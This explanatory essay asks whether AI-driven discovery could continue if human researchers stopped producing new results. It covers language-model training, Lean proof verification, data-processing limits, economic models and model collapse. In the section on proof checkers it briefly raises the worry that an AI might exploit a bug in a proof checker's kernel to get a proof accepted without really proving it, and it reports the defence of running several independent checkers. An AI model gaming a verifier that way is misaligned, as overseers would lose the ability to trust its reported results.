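# Whether AI-driven discovery can continue without new results from human researchers

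## What AI-driven discovery takes from human researchers

AI-driven discovery is research in which an AI system does a substantial part of finding a result, not only the writing or the calculation. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue any text they receive. Others are narrower and predict one kind of thing, such as the shape of a protein or the path of a storm. All of them started from things people had made, such as papers, measurements, software and lists of unsolved problems. Whether they could keep making discoveries if people stopped adding to these materials depends on which steps rely on human work, and more steps do than training on text.

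In the last few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in mathematics, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A proof found with Anthropic's Claude models came out on November 20, 2026, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) certified it the next day. In software security, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted 39 disclosed flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. It attributed at least 18 of the 39 to AI in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

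### How a language model is built

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, chemistry, the standard moves of a proof and the usual way of reporting an experiment because they all help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in.

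The makeup of the text is clearest for OLMo 2, whose ingredients are published. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its pretraining mix combines web pages, academic papers, preprints in science and engineering, mathematical web pages, a collection of proofs and mathematical code, Wikipedia, and programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. The smaller versions of OLMo 2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which is one pass through the whole mix. The largest trained on 6 trillion, so it repeated much of the text.

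Commercial developers publish less detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists web crawls, licensed and private datasets, some users' conversations, printed texts that the company acquired, and synthetic data. Synthetic data comes from a model or simulation rather than from people or measurement. For Opus 5, it came from speech-to-text systems and other language models, including some that Anthropic has never released. So a current model already learns partly from machine-made text. Experiments can test whether this does harm over many generations, an effect researchers call model collapse.

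A freshly pretrained model continues text but is not yet much use as an assistant or a researcher, so developers train it further. Part of this training still depends directly on people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who choose between answers, test the models for safety and try to make them misbehave. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

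The score can come from human preferences or from a verifier, a check outside the model that accepts or rejects its output, such as a program's tests or a laboratory measurement. A model that learns from a verifier can be rewarded for an answer that no person has written down. METR offers the move to training with verifiers as one possible explanation for the quick change since April 2025, when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why models that had memorised so much had not made a single discovery.

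### Verifiers and proof checkers

Verifiers differ in speed and in how conclusive their results are. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compare mathematics with the search for new materials. In mathematics, software confirms a proof or returns a detailed list of errors within seconds. For a proposed material, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

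Proof checkers do the fast kind of checking in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof step by step and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The most relevant one here is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs, and as the most popular such language among mathematicians. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and then its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only after its kernel, a small trusted component, has checked it.

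A kernel is software and can contain bugs. AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026, and some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who wrote one of the newer checkers, calls that worry theoretical so far. But Lean's developers advise users to export each proof and run it through several checkers by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to all share the same bug. The volunteers who examined the Riemann proof did this. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

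Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any exponent n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. A natural-looking two-line version in Lean compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no proof, but a true statement that isn't the intended theorem can pass every check, so somebody has to read the statement.

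Reading a formal statement to check that it matches the intended theorem can be a large job. In October 2026 OpenAI published many mathematical papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. The Xena blog reports that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

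### From model to research agent

A research agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. Bisht and colleagues find that nearly all of them search published literature, run tools and code, assign different roles to several copies of the model (one of them usually a critic), revise their work repeatedly in response to the critic, and use a shared notebook to carry results from one step to the next. A minority also operate laboratory equipment.

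The model receives a task and writes a search query. The software fetches the papers and adds their text to the model's input. The model then proposes a proof, program or experiment. The software runs it and returns the output to the model, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses a language model to write short programs that construct mathematical objects, scores the objects, and generates new programs from those that scored better.

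Looking things up matters because a model's own knowledge ends at some date. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of June. Anything people published over the summer can reach the model only through retrieval or a user who pastes it in. Bisht and colleagues point out that retrieval gives a model access only to information that already exists.

### Where human work goes in

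Human researchers' largest contribution by volume is pretraining text. For example, OLMo 2's training mix includes proofs, so a model trained on them has already processed many arguments by contradiction before anyone gives it a problem.

Models also use human researchers' papers while they work on a problem. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that ChatGPT is "fantastic in finding the right references", including connections that an ordinary scholarly search engine misses. Some of the earlier apparent breakthroughs by AI in mathematics were old proofs that the model had found in obscure publications.

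AI-driven discovery also uses curated datasets, which contain data that people measured and put into a common form. The protein model AlphaFold is the usual example. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella points out in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* that AlphaFold would not have succeeded without the knowledge of protein structures that people had already assembled.

Software and formal libraries are an easily overlooked contribution from human researchers. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, holds over two million lines of carefully curated code and covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate study, by Taylor's account. At a workshop described in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), participants spent five eight-hour days finishing a formal proof of the prime number theorem, a result about a century old. The benefit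 was the definitions and intermediate results they added to the library, which anyone can now reuse. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends directly only on Mathlib. Mathlib also supplied the statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had already vetted.

People also choose most of the questions. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes up to summer 2026 were on problems Erdős left behind. For its October papers, OpenAI also gave its model existing questions, about 4,000 open problems, and published work on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

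The instructions can be simple. Anthropic's staff prompted one model with a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw in a given program, and engineers without security training got working attacks overnight. METR cautions, however, that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying its output.

Human researchers also check answers. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a popular method for finding the minimum of a function always converges. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct and interesting steps. Ryu picked out those steps and fed them back in, and within about 12 hours spread over three days he had a proof of a simplified case. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine. By the following autumn software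 was doing more of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks that a mathematician at MIT had an AI coding tool run on all 175,187 files of the proof. People still need to check work that has no formal proof. Within days of OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 in need of repair, which they regard as normal for frontier mathematics.

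These channels overlap. When a group of mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for permutations with a certain extreme property, its program contained high-dimensional cubes they had not asked for. The mathematicians noticed the cubes by reading the code, which is hard to classify as either checking an answer or having an idea.

### The existing record, new human results, and what "stop" could mean

The existing record is everything that people have already published, measured or stored. New human results are the measurements, ideas, proofs, definitions, questions and corrections that people add to it from now on. If human research ended tomorrow, developers could still train new models on the existing record, agents could still search it, and Mathlib would still compile.

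The written record contains only part of what researchers know, and published papers contain only part of that record. Bisht and colleagues stress two gaps in the literature that models learn from. One is failed experiments, which journals seldom publish. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The model's suggestions for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those of experienced chemists. The other gap is tacit knowledge, such as which published recipe needs an adjustment that nobody wrote down, or which result looks too clean. Someone could still type up old failures from notebooks after human research had stopped, but tacit knowledge would be lost with the people who have it.

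If human researchers stopped producing new results, that could mean, among other things, that they stopped making new measurements. Some discoveries depend on measurement. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, and it was eventually explained by a new class of solids, the quasicrystals. The discovery required examining the material, but a person need not do this, since in an automated laboratory software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Measurement would therefore end only where no such laboratory can do the job.

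A lack of new results from human researchers could mean that people stop contributing new ideas. These include definitions, conjectures, questions like those Paul Erdős posed, and combinations of fields, such as the one Claude Shannon made in 1948 when he used probability theory and electrical engineering to create information theory. Models could still work through the questions people have already asked and pose their own.

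"Without new results from human researchers" could also mean that people stop checking and correcting. Papers and proofs would keep appearing, but nobody would catch mistakes like the sign error that led to the withdrawal of three OpenAI papers, or read 5,600 lines of definitions to see whether they define the right objects.

The evidence bears unevenly on these possibilities. Mathematics hardly needs new measurements, so even a long run of AI proofs reveals little about what would happen if nobody measured anything new. Models of proteins and weather depend on measured data, so they are better evidence on that question, but they reveal less about the supply of ideas. The closest test of that is to hide a known human result from a model and see whether the model can find it. Evidence about checking comes from retractions and repairs, and from studies of how AI-written papers affect a scientific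 literature.

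## The argument that AI needs new human results, and the limits in principle

Several scientists and philosophers think AI cannot carry on research alone because it depends on what people supply. Most of them state only part of the argument. Put in one place, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What an AI system knows about the world comes from material that human researchers produced.
2. A fixed body of material supports only a limited number of discoveries.
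3. Only people can add what is missing from it.
4. Therefore, if people stop adding new results, AI-driven discovery will slow down and eventually stop.

Alessandra Buccella argues in Live Science that AI models don't learn from the world directly, and that their designers decide what the models' world contains by choosing the datasets. On this account, AlphaFold provides no new knowledge of its own and only makes existing information quicker to analyse.

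In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the astrobiologist Walker (2025) gives an example of AI running out of data to learn from. AlphaFold learned from more than 150,000 protein structures that people had determined by experiment, and it works well for proteins made of the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of amino acids, and a larger model wouldn't help with proteins built from those because "the necessary data does not exist."

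*Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that only people can fill some gaps in scientific knowledge. It gives the example of dark matter, saying that no AI can work out what it is by pure logic, so an AI will have to rely on a physical detector whose parts constantly need attention. The piece adds that human experimenters will ask questions an AI can't.

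Not all of these writers would accept the conclusion. The Scientific American piece predicts that AI will revolutionise science as a tool. Buccella comes closest to accepting it, writing that AI may never be able to automate science.

The argument also has to account for what AI has already done. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in scientific discovery, treats a "data wall", the point at which good training data runs short, as a serious concern, and predicts that synthetic data will ease the problem without removing it. But it also finds that strong versions of the view that AI merely reproduces existing knowledge have become harder to defend. A system that starts with only what people wrote can still derive something nobody wrote. So even if Buccella is right about where the knowledge comes from, the argument still depends on how much AI can derive from a fixed record and on whether anything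 other than people can add to it.

### An AI in Babylon

In *All the math we will not see*, the mathematician Della Corte (2026) asks readers to imagine that Babylon in 600 BC had today's AI technology, including GPUs, and trained its AI on Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics. Della Corte doubts that anyone would expect this AI to produce Archimedes' results on the stability of paraboloids, or to solve the brachistochrone problem, which asks for the curve down which a bead slides fastest between two points. Della Corte then moves the experiment to London in 1550, where again few people would expect the AI to arrive at C\*-algebras (structures that generalise the matrices of quantum mechanics), ∞-categories, or forcing, a method for proving that the axioms of set theory leave a question open.

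Della Corte's main reason is that mathematics does not extrapolate from its earlier state, rather than that it is difficult. Some new mathematics grows from within the subject, and some comes from practical needs. Mathematicians settle other parts by agreement, as when one set of axioms for set theory became standard, and the taste of a period also plays a role. Della Corte thinks people apply a double standard, because anyone who knows how mathematics turned out hesitates to say that a machine could have extrapolated it from the past, yet many are confident that a machine can extrapolate its future from the present.

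Della Corte divides mathematical work into three ingredients: the existing mathematics that the person or machine knows (A), stimulus from the world (B), and internal labour (C), about which we know very little. B includes sensory experience, spatial intuition, practical needs (mapmaking for differential geometry, heat engines for Fourier analysis) and phenomena that people want to understand or control, such as gambling and the weather. A mathematician knows a tiny fraction of existing mathematics, and stimulus from the world constantly redirects their internal labour. A language model knows an enormous amount of mathematics but gets almost no stimulus from the world. Della Corte infers that C must be doing something very different in the two cases.

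The thought experiment makes an uneven comparison. It gives the Babylonian AI a single body of training data and then tests it on a problem that Johann Bernoulli posed in 1696, some 2,300 years later. A Babylonian mathematician would have failed too. Over those centuries, a long succession of people added to the record and kept dealing with the world, so the fair comparison is with an AI that could do both for as long. Researchers have begun to try more modest versions of the experiment with vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. But the point about B still holds despite this objection, because predicting text for longer would not give the machine a harbour to survey or a steam engine to improve.

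In a comment below the essay, the mathematician Dominique Manchon writes that A(≤t), all the mathematics that exists at time t, now contains S(≤t), the low-quality AI output, or "slop", produced up to then. Manchon expects this to lower the quality of A(t+1), the mathematics produced next, and thinks the same holds beyond mathematics. If so, slop would degrade a record that people had stopped adding to, by an amount that depends on what gets filtered out. A proof checker can keep false theorems out of a library, but it also accepts pointless theorems if their proofs are correct.

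### What processing cannot add

Information theory gives some support to the premise that a fixed record runs out. Let W be a fact about the world that nobody knows yet, D all the available data, and Z anything that a program computes from D, such as a prediction, a set of synthetic training examples, or everything that a team of research agents writes. The mutual information I(W;Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about W on average. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty that one fair coin toss resolves. The data processing inequality then states:

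I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;D)

In words, knowing Z can't reduce uncertainty about W by more than knowing D would. The proof takes a few lines. The information that D and Z together carry about W splits in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;Z|D) = I(W;Z) + I(W;D|Z)

The bar means "given". I(W;Z|D) is zero because Z came from D and adds nothing about W once D is known, and I(W;D|Z) is never negative. Dropping both terms therefore leaves the inequality I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;D).

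For example, a crystal might have any of eight structures, all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes 3 bits of information, since 2³ = 8. An experiment that narrows the choice to two structures supplies 2 bits. However long a program analyses that result, and however many copies of it work on the problem, the two remaining structures will stay equally likely until a person or a machine examines the crystal again.

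If a physical theory favours one of the two, that theory was part of D and the calculation should have counted it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the bound for observations and background knowledge together: "A fixed computation cannot manufacture information about an external mechanism from nothing." A language model trained on its predecessor's output is also a Z, though a more elaborate one. It can reveal no more about the side effects of an untested drug, or the makeup of dark matter, than existing measurements allow.

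This is an upper limit, though, and nobody knows how high it is. The same paper notes that a deeper search, or a better way of representing the data, can make more of the fixed information accessible. Two published measurements may together answer a question that no one has thought to use them for. The inequality permits all such discoveries but gives no estimate of how many remain.

The mathematics is the same whoever collects the data. If an instrument takes a new reading D′, then I(W; D and D′ together) is at least as large as I(W;D), whether a graduate student or a control program pointed the instrument. The dark matter example therefore supports the claim that AI needs new measurements, but not that it needs new results from human researchers. Somebody may have to repair the detector, but a repair is not a research result. The stronger conclusion follows only if machines can't choose,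 carry out and interpret measurements well enough, which is a question about laboratories that information theory can't answer.

### What deduction can add

The inequality holds for mathematics but is almost useless there. Once mathematicians fix the axioms, every theorem that follows from them is already certain in Shannon's sense, so data has no uncertainty to reduce and both sides of the inequality are zero. When someone proves a theorem, people evidently learn something that Shannon's measure does not capture.

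Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem with this argument to its assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power. The product of two large primes, for example, completely determines them, so by Shannon's measure anyone who has the product already has all the information about the primes. In practice, finding them can take longer than anyone can wait, and some encryption depends on this. An observer with limited computing power therefore learns something new when a long computation finishes. The paper defines epiplexity, a measure of the structure that such an observer can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it. It also cites AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, starting from the rules.

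In one of their experiments, a model learned a skill that the source of its training data didn't use. They made random tables giving, for each of eight symbols, the probability of the symbol that comes next. A simple program read each table and produced a sequence of 512 symbols. They then hid part of each table and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on what remained. To predict well, the model had to use the visible part of the table and estimate the hidden part from the symbols it had already seen. It learned to do both, although the program that produced the data had never estimated anything.

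Finzi and colleagues compare this with a murder mystery. The author picks the murderer and then writes the clues, whereas a model that predicts the name in the last chapter has to reason from the clues to the culprit. So learning from human text doesn't by itself limit a model to the reasoning done by the people who wrote it. The experiment is tiny, however. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, which doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular new task.

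Deduction is also only a partial answer to Della Corte's argument. The theorems about C\*-algebras follow from axioms and definitions, but nobody had those axioms in 1550, and deduction doesn't produce axioms or determine which definitions are worth studying. A program could list every definition expressible in set theory, including the one for C\*-algebras, but mathematicians took an interest in that definition partly because of quantum mechanics, which came from experiments.

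### What a closed loop costs

If computation is the limit in mathematics, it matters how fast the computation grows. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a loop in which an AI generates candidate results, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the AI retrains on the accepted ones.

Their estimate of how many candidates the loop must generate assumes that some results are much easier to stumble on than others. The chance of generating the j-th most likely valid result falls off as j^(−α), with α greater than 1, so the number of candidates needed to find n different results grows as n^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many candidates, because the loop keeps producing results that it already has. Discovery continues in this model, but each new result takes more candidates than the last. The growth rate would be different if the difficulty of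 results were distributed differently.

Retraining can make some discoveries harder to reach, because each round makes accepted results, and others like them, more probable. If nothing counteracts this, the relative chance of an undiscovered result can shrink exponentially, and there is a positive probability that the loop will never find a result it could have found at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that tying the generator to a fixed reference, either the original pretrained model or a continued replay of the original data, prevents this. The existing record could therefore keep the loop's range of possible results from narrowing even if nobody added to it, but it could not widen that range, because a result with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability.

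Errors are a more serious problem outside mathematics. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct candidate and wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 incorrect ones, and that 80% of candidates are incorrect. If one candidate in ten is new and correct, the verifier accepts about one false result for every 125 discoveries. Once the easy discoveries are gone and only one candidate in 10,000 is new and correct, the same verifier accepts eight false results for every discovery. A formal proof checker largely avoids this problem because it accepts almost no false results, but a quick simulation of a material does not. Since the AI trains on what the verifier accepts, each mistake can also make similar mistakes more likely.

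In this model, people can help the loop by improving the direction of the search, checking results more accurately and contributing their own candidates, and the benefits multiply. Human guidance can also lead the AI to results it would practically never have generated otherwise. But Avestimehr and colleagues list mutation, recombination of earlier results and broader exploration as other ways to do this, so the mathematics doesn't settle whether people are necessary. They consider human guidance indispensable for scientific hypotheses that would take years, or instruments that don't exist yet, to verify. Their model treats discoveries as separate items that already exist in a space of possibilities, and they acknowledge that it leaves out new measurements and new ways of framing a subject, which are much of what Della Corte means by B and C.

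### Human and machine research as inputs

Economists approach the question through the idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of technology to the amount of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this one:

growth rate of A = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and a is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and β how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. An estimate for the economy from 1930 to 2015 puts β at 3.1, assuming no duplication (λ = 1). At that value, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many researchers each time technology doubles.

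With λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, the paper projects that technology could advance about 50-fold in the decade after AI research effort matches human effort, equivalent to more than 300 years at the usual pace. But the model counts human and AI researchers alike in a single number, S. Anyone who believes that AI needs new human results will reject that assumption, so the projection can't settle the disagreement.

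To test the step, one has to separate the two kinds of research. Let H be human research, M machine research and Y their combined output, and weight them equally:

Y = (0.5·H^ρ + 0.5·M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how well one kind can substitute for the other. Economists often convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) does in a model of people and technology at work. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like bricklayers and bricks.

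If ρ = −1, then σ = 1/2 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2HM/(H + M). With H = 1, output approaches 2 as M grows but never reaches it. If human research falls to H = 0.1, that limit drops to 0.2. If ρ = 0.5, then σ = 2, and with no human research Y = 0.25M, so output keeps growing for as long as machine research does.

| Human research (H) | Machine research (M) | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = 0.5 |
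|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.20 | 26.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 |

The same hundredfold supply of machine research produces nothing in one case and 25 times the original output in the other. The result also depends on what H measures. If machines need a continuing supply of new human results, H drops to zero when people stop doing research, and at ρ = −1 output also drops to zero. If they need only the existing record, H stays constant and output levels off at its ceiling. H could also decline without anyone deciding to stop, since in some economic models AI weakens people's incentive to learn.

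The value of ρ may not stay constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into complementary tasks, some of which only people can do, and lets the human-only share shrink as technology improves. If σ is 1/2, the maximum output with unlimited machines is L/s², where L is the number of human researchers and s is the share of tasks only they can do. Cutting s from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling fourfold. But the model assumes that some tasks always remain human-only. Each 1% advance in technology shrinks s by a fixed percentage, so s gets very small but never reaches zero, and output without human researchers is still zero.

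The nearest attempt to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between research computing and staff, is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the labs bought far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58 and suggests that the two are strong substitutes. But the labs' best models also grew, and each experiment near the frontier needed more computing. When the paper counts experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the estimate becomes −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make staff and experiments nearly perfect complements.

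The two estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations of firms, and their inputs are rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab spent a third as much computing on research as on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. More importantly, they estimated how well computing substitutes for human staff, while the argument here is about whether machine research substitutes for human research. They assumed that AI did none of the labs' thinking before 2025. As long as M is close to zero, its relationship with H can't be estimated, and there appears to be no direct estimate of ρ yet. A single value might mean little anyway, because theorems and clinical trials depend on people in such different ways.

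### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion. They agree that, at least in mathematics, coding and science, most of the human data that could improve a strong system has been used or soon will be, and that existing human data can't capture new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. But they think the missing data will come from AI systems acting in the world and observing what happens.

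Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton go further and treat human judgement as a limit on AI. When experts score a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system can't learn a better strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on real-world results, such as the tensile strength of a new material or the measured level of carbon dioxide. On their view, more human input of the wrong kind would hold discovery back, which is nearly the opposite of the premise that only people can supply what is missing.

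Silver and Sutton also offer a version of the Babylon thought experiment. They write that an AI trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Without contact with reality, they argue, any such system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." Della Corte would agree, but disagrees with them about what provides that contact. Silver and Sutton say people got past each of those stages by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and they see no reason why an agent with sensors, a telescope or a robotic arm could not do the same.

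AlphaProof shows that a system can go far beyond its human examples when a verifier is fast and reliable, although it still started from human proofs and a human-made checker. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this type succeeded on closed problems with precise rewards and did not make the leap to open-ended ones. They predict that language models and grounded rewards will close that gap. Their forecast also requires agents that keep learning throughout their lives, and as of August 2026 *Quo Vadis?* still found current models generally unable to do that robustly after deployment. Even if the forecast is right, physical experience takes time. They note that a new drug needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, which could naturally slow AI's progress.

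### A different science

Della Corte expects AI to go on producing results of the highest technical difficulty, and perhaps one day to propose new paradigms, but argues that its mathematics "will be its own, not a substitute for the one we would have produced." Della Corte also fears that if everyone adopts similar tools too quickly in teaching, research and peer review, mathematics will become more uniform and depend more on where it happened to start. Silver and Sutton also expect AI's reasoning to differ from that of human mathematicians, but are more optimistic about it. They think more efficient ways of reasoning than human language surely exist, and that AlphaProof already proves theorems quite differently from a mathematician.

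Whether that would count as continuing depends on one's view of progress. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts two models. On the checklist model, mathematics advances by proving the problems that people fairly recently listed as major. On the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended and develops in negotiation with human purposes, desires and experience. An AI working through the existing list would make steady progress on the checklist model with no new human input, at least until it finished the list. On the generative encounter model, the same proofs could leave out most of what had made mathematics progress.

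Walker and Buccella say something similar of science in general. Walker, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, doubts that science is a fixed method that a machine could follow step by step, and Buccella ties science's authority to shared human goals. But a true theorem is true whoever finds it, and a drug that works will work for patients who don't understand how it was designed. If this view is right, people who no longer contribute lose their part in deciding what to find out, and possibly their understanding of the answers. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

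## Training models on the output of models

If people stopped publishing new results, AI models would write a growing share of the text available for training. Each model would then learn partly from the output of earlier ones, which can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety that builds up over generations. This matters for discovery because a model that has lost obscure facts and methods can no longer use them.

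### How copying loses information

Suppose a word appears once in a collection of 30,000 words. A simple language model trained on the collection gives that word a probability of about 1 in 30,000. If the model then writes 30,000 words, the chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/30,000)^30,000, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on the new text can't write the word, and neither can any later model trained in the same way. A word that started with 100 appearances is almost certain to survive. Chance can also make errors more common, since a misspelling that happens to turn up four times becomes part of what the next model learns.

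Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They call the disappearance of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has little variety left. They prove that a simple process that draws each generation from the frequencies in the previous one always ends with a single outcome repeated.

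"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) traces the damage from training on model output to three kinds of error. A finite sample misses things, such as rare words. A model may also be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements that form two humps. Finally, training may not find the best version of the model. Larger samples remove only the sampling error.

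### Estimating a mean over many generations

A small example illustrates the sampling error. Someone measures a quantity n = 100 times, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The average of the measurements has a variance of 1/n = 0.01, so its typical error is √0.01 = 0.1. This average stands in for the first model. To produce synthetic data, a computer draws 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on the average, again with a standard deviation of 1.

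If the synthetic numbers replace the real ones, the second estimate is the average of the synthetic numbers. It equals the first estimate plus a new random error with variance 1/n. The third estimate contains both of these errors plus a new one. Variances of independent errors add, so after t generations the variance is t/n. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses this process in any number of dimensions.

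If the data accumulate instead, generation t averages the original 100 measurements together with all the synthetic batches so far. The newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its random error moves the estimate by 1/t as much, and adds 1/t² as much variance. The total is

(1/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, derived this limit for linear regression, and Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that it holds for a large family of statistical models when the datasets are large.

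In an intermediate case, the real data disappear but each synthetic dataset is bigger than the last. If generation i draws 100·i numbers, the variance is (1/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which grows without limit but very slowly. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for simple models, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or someone keeps the old data. Doubling the dataset every generation would be fast enough in this example, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

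| Data for each new estimate | Variance after t generations | Typical error at t = 10 | Typical error at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | t/n | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Latest synthetic batch only, growing in size | (1/n)·Σ1/i | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Original data plus all synthetic batches | (1/n)·Σ1/i² | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| A fresh real batch every generation, all kept | 1/(nt) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

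Keeping the old data prevents the collapse, but it doesn't substitute for new measurements. After 100 generations the accumulated pool holds 10,000 numbers, and its average is about as accurate as the average of 61 real measurements. The 100 real measurements alone would have done better, with an error of 0.1, and 10,000 real measurements would have an error of 0.01. By the data processing inequality, the synthetic numbers contain no information about the quantity that wasn't in the original measurements.

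### Experiments with trained models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained the model further on Wikipedia text, then gave it each passage of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. Its output became the training set for the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. Over the generations, perplexity on the original Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

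The model was poor even when trained on real text. Prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, it described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". The next generation, trained on its output, placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

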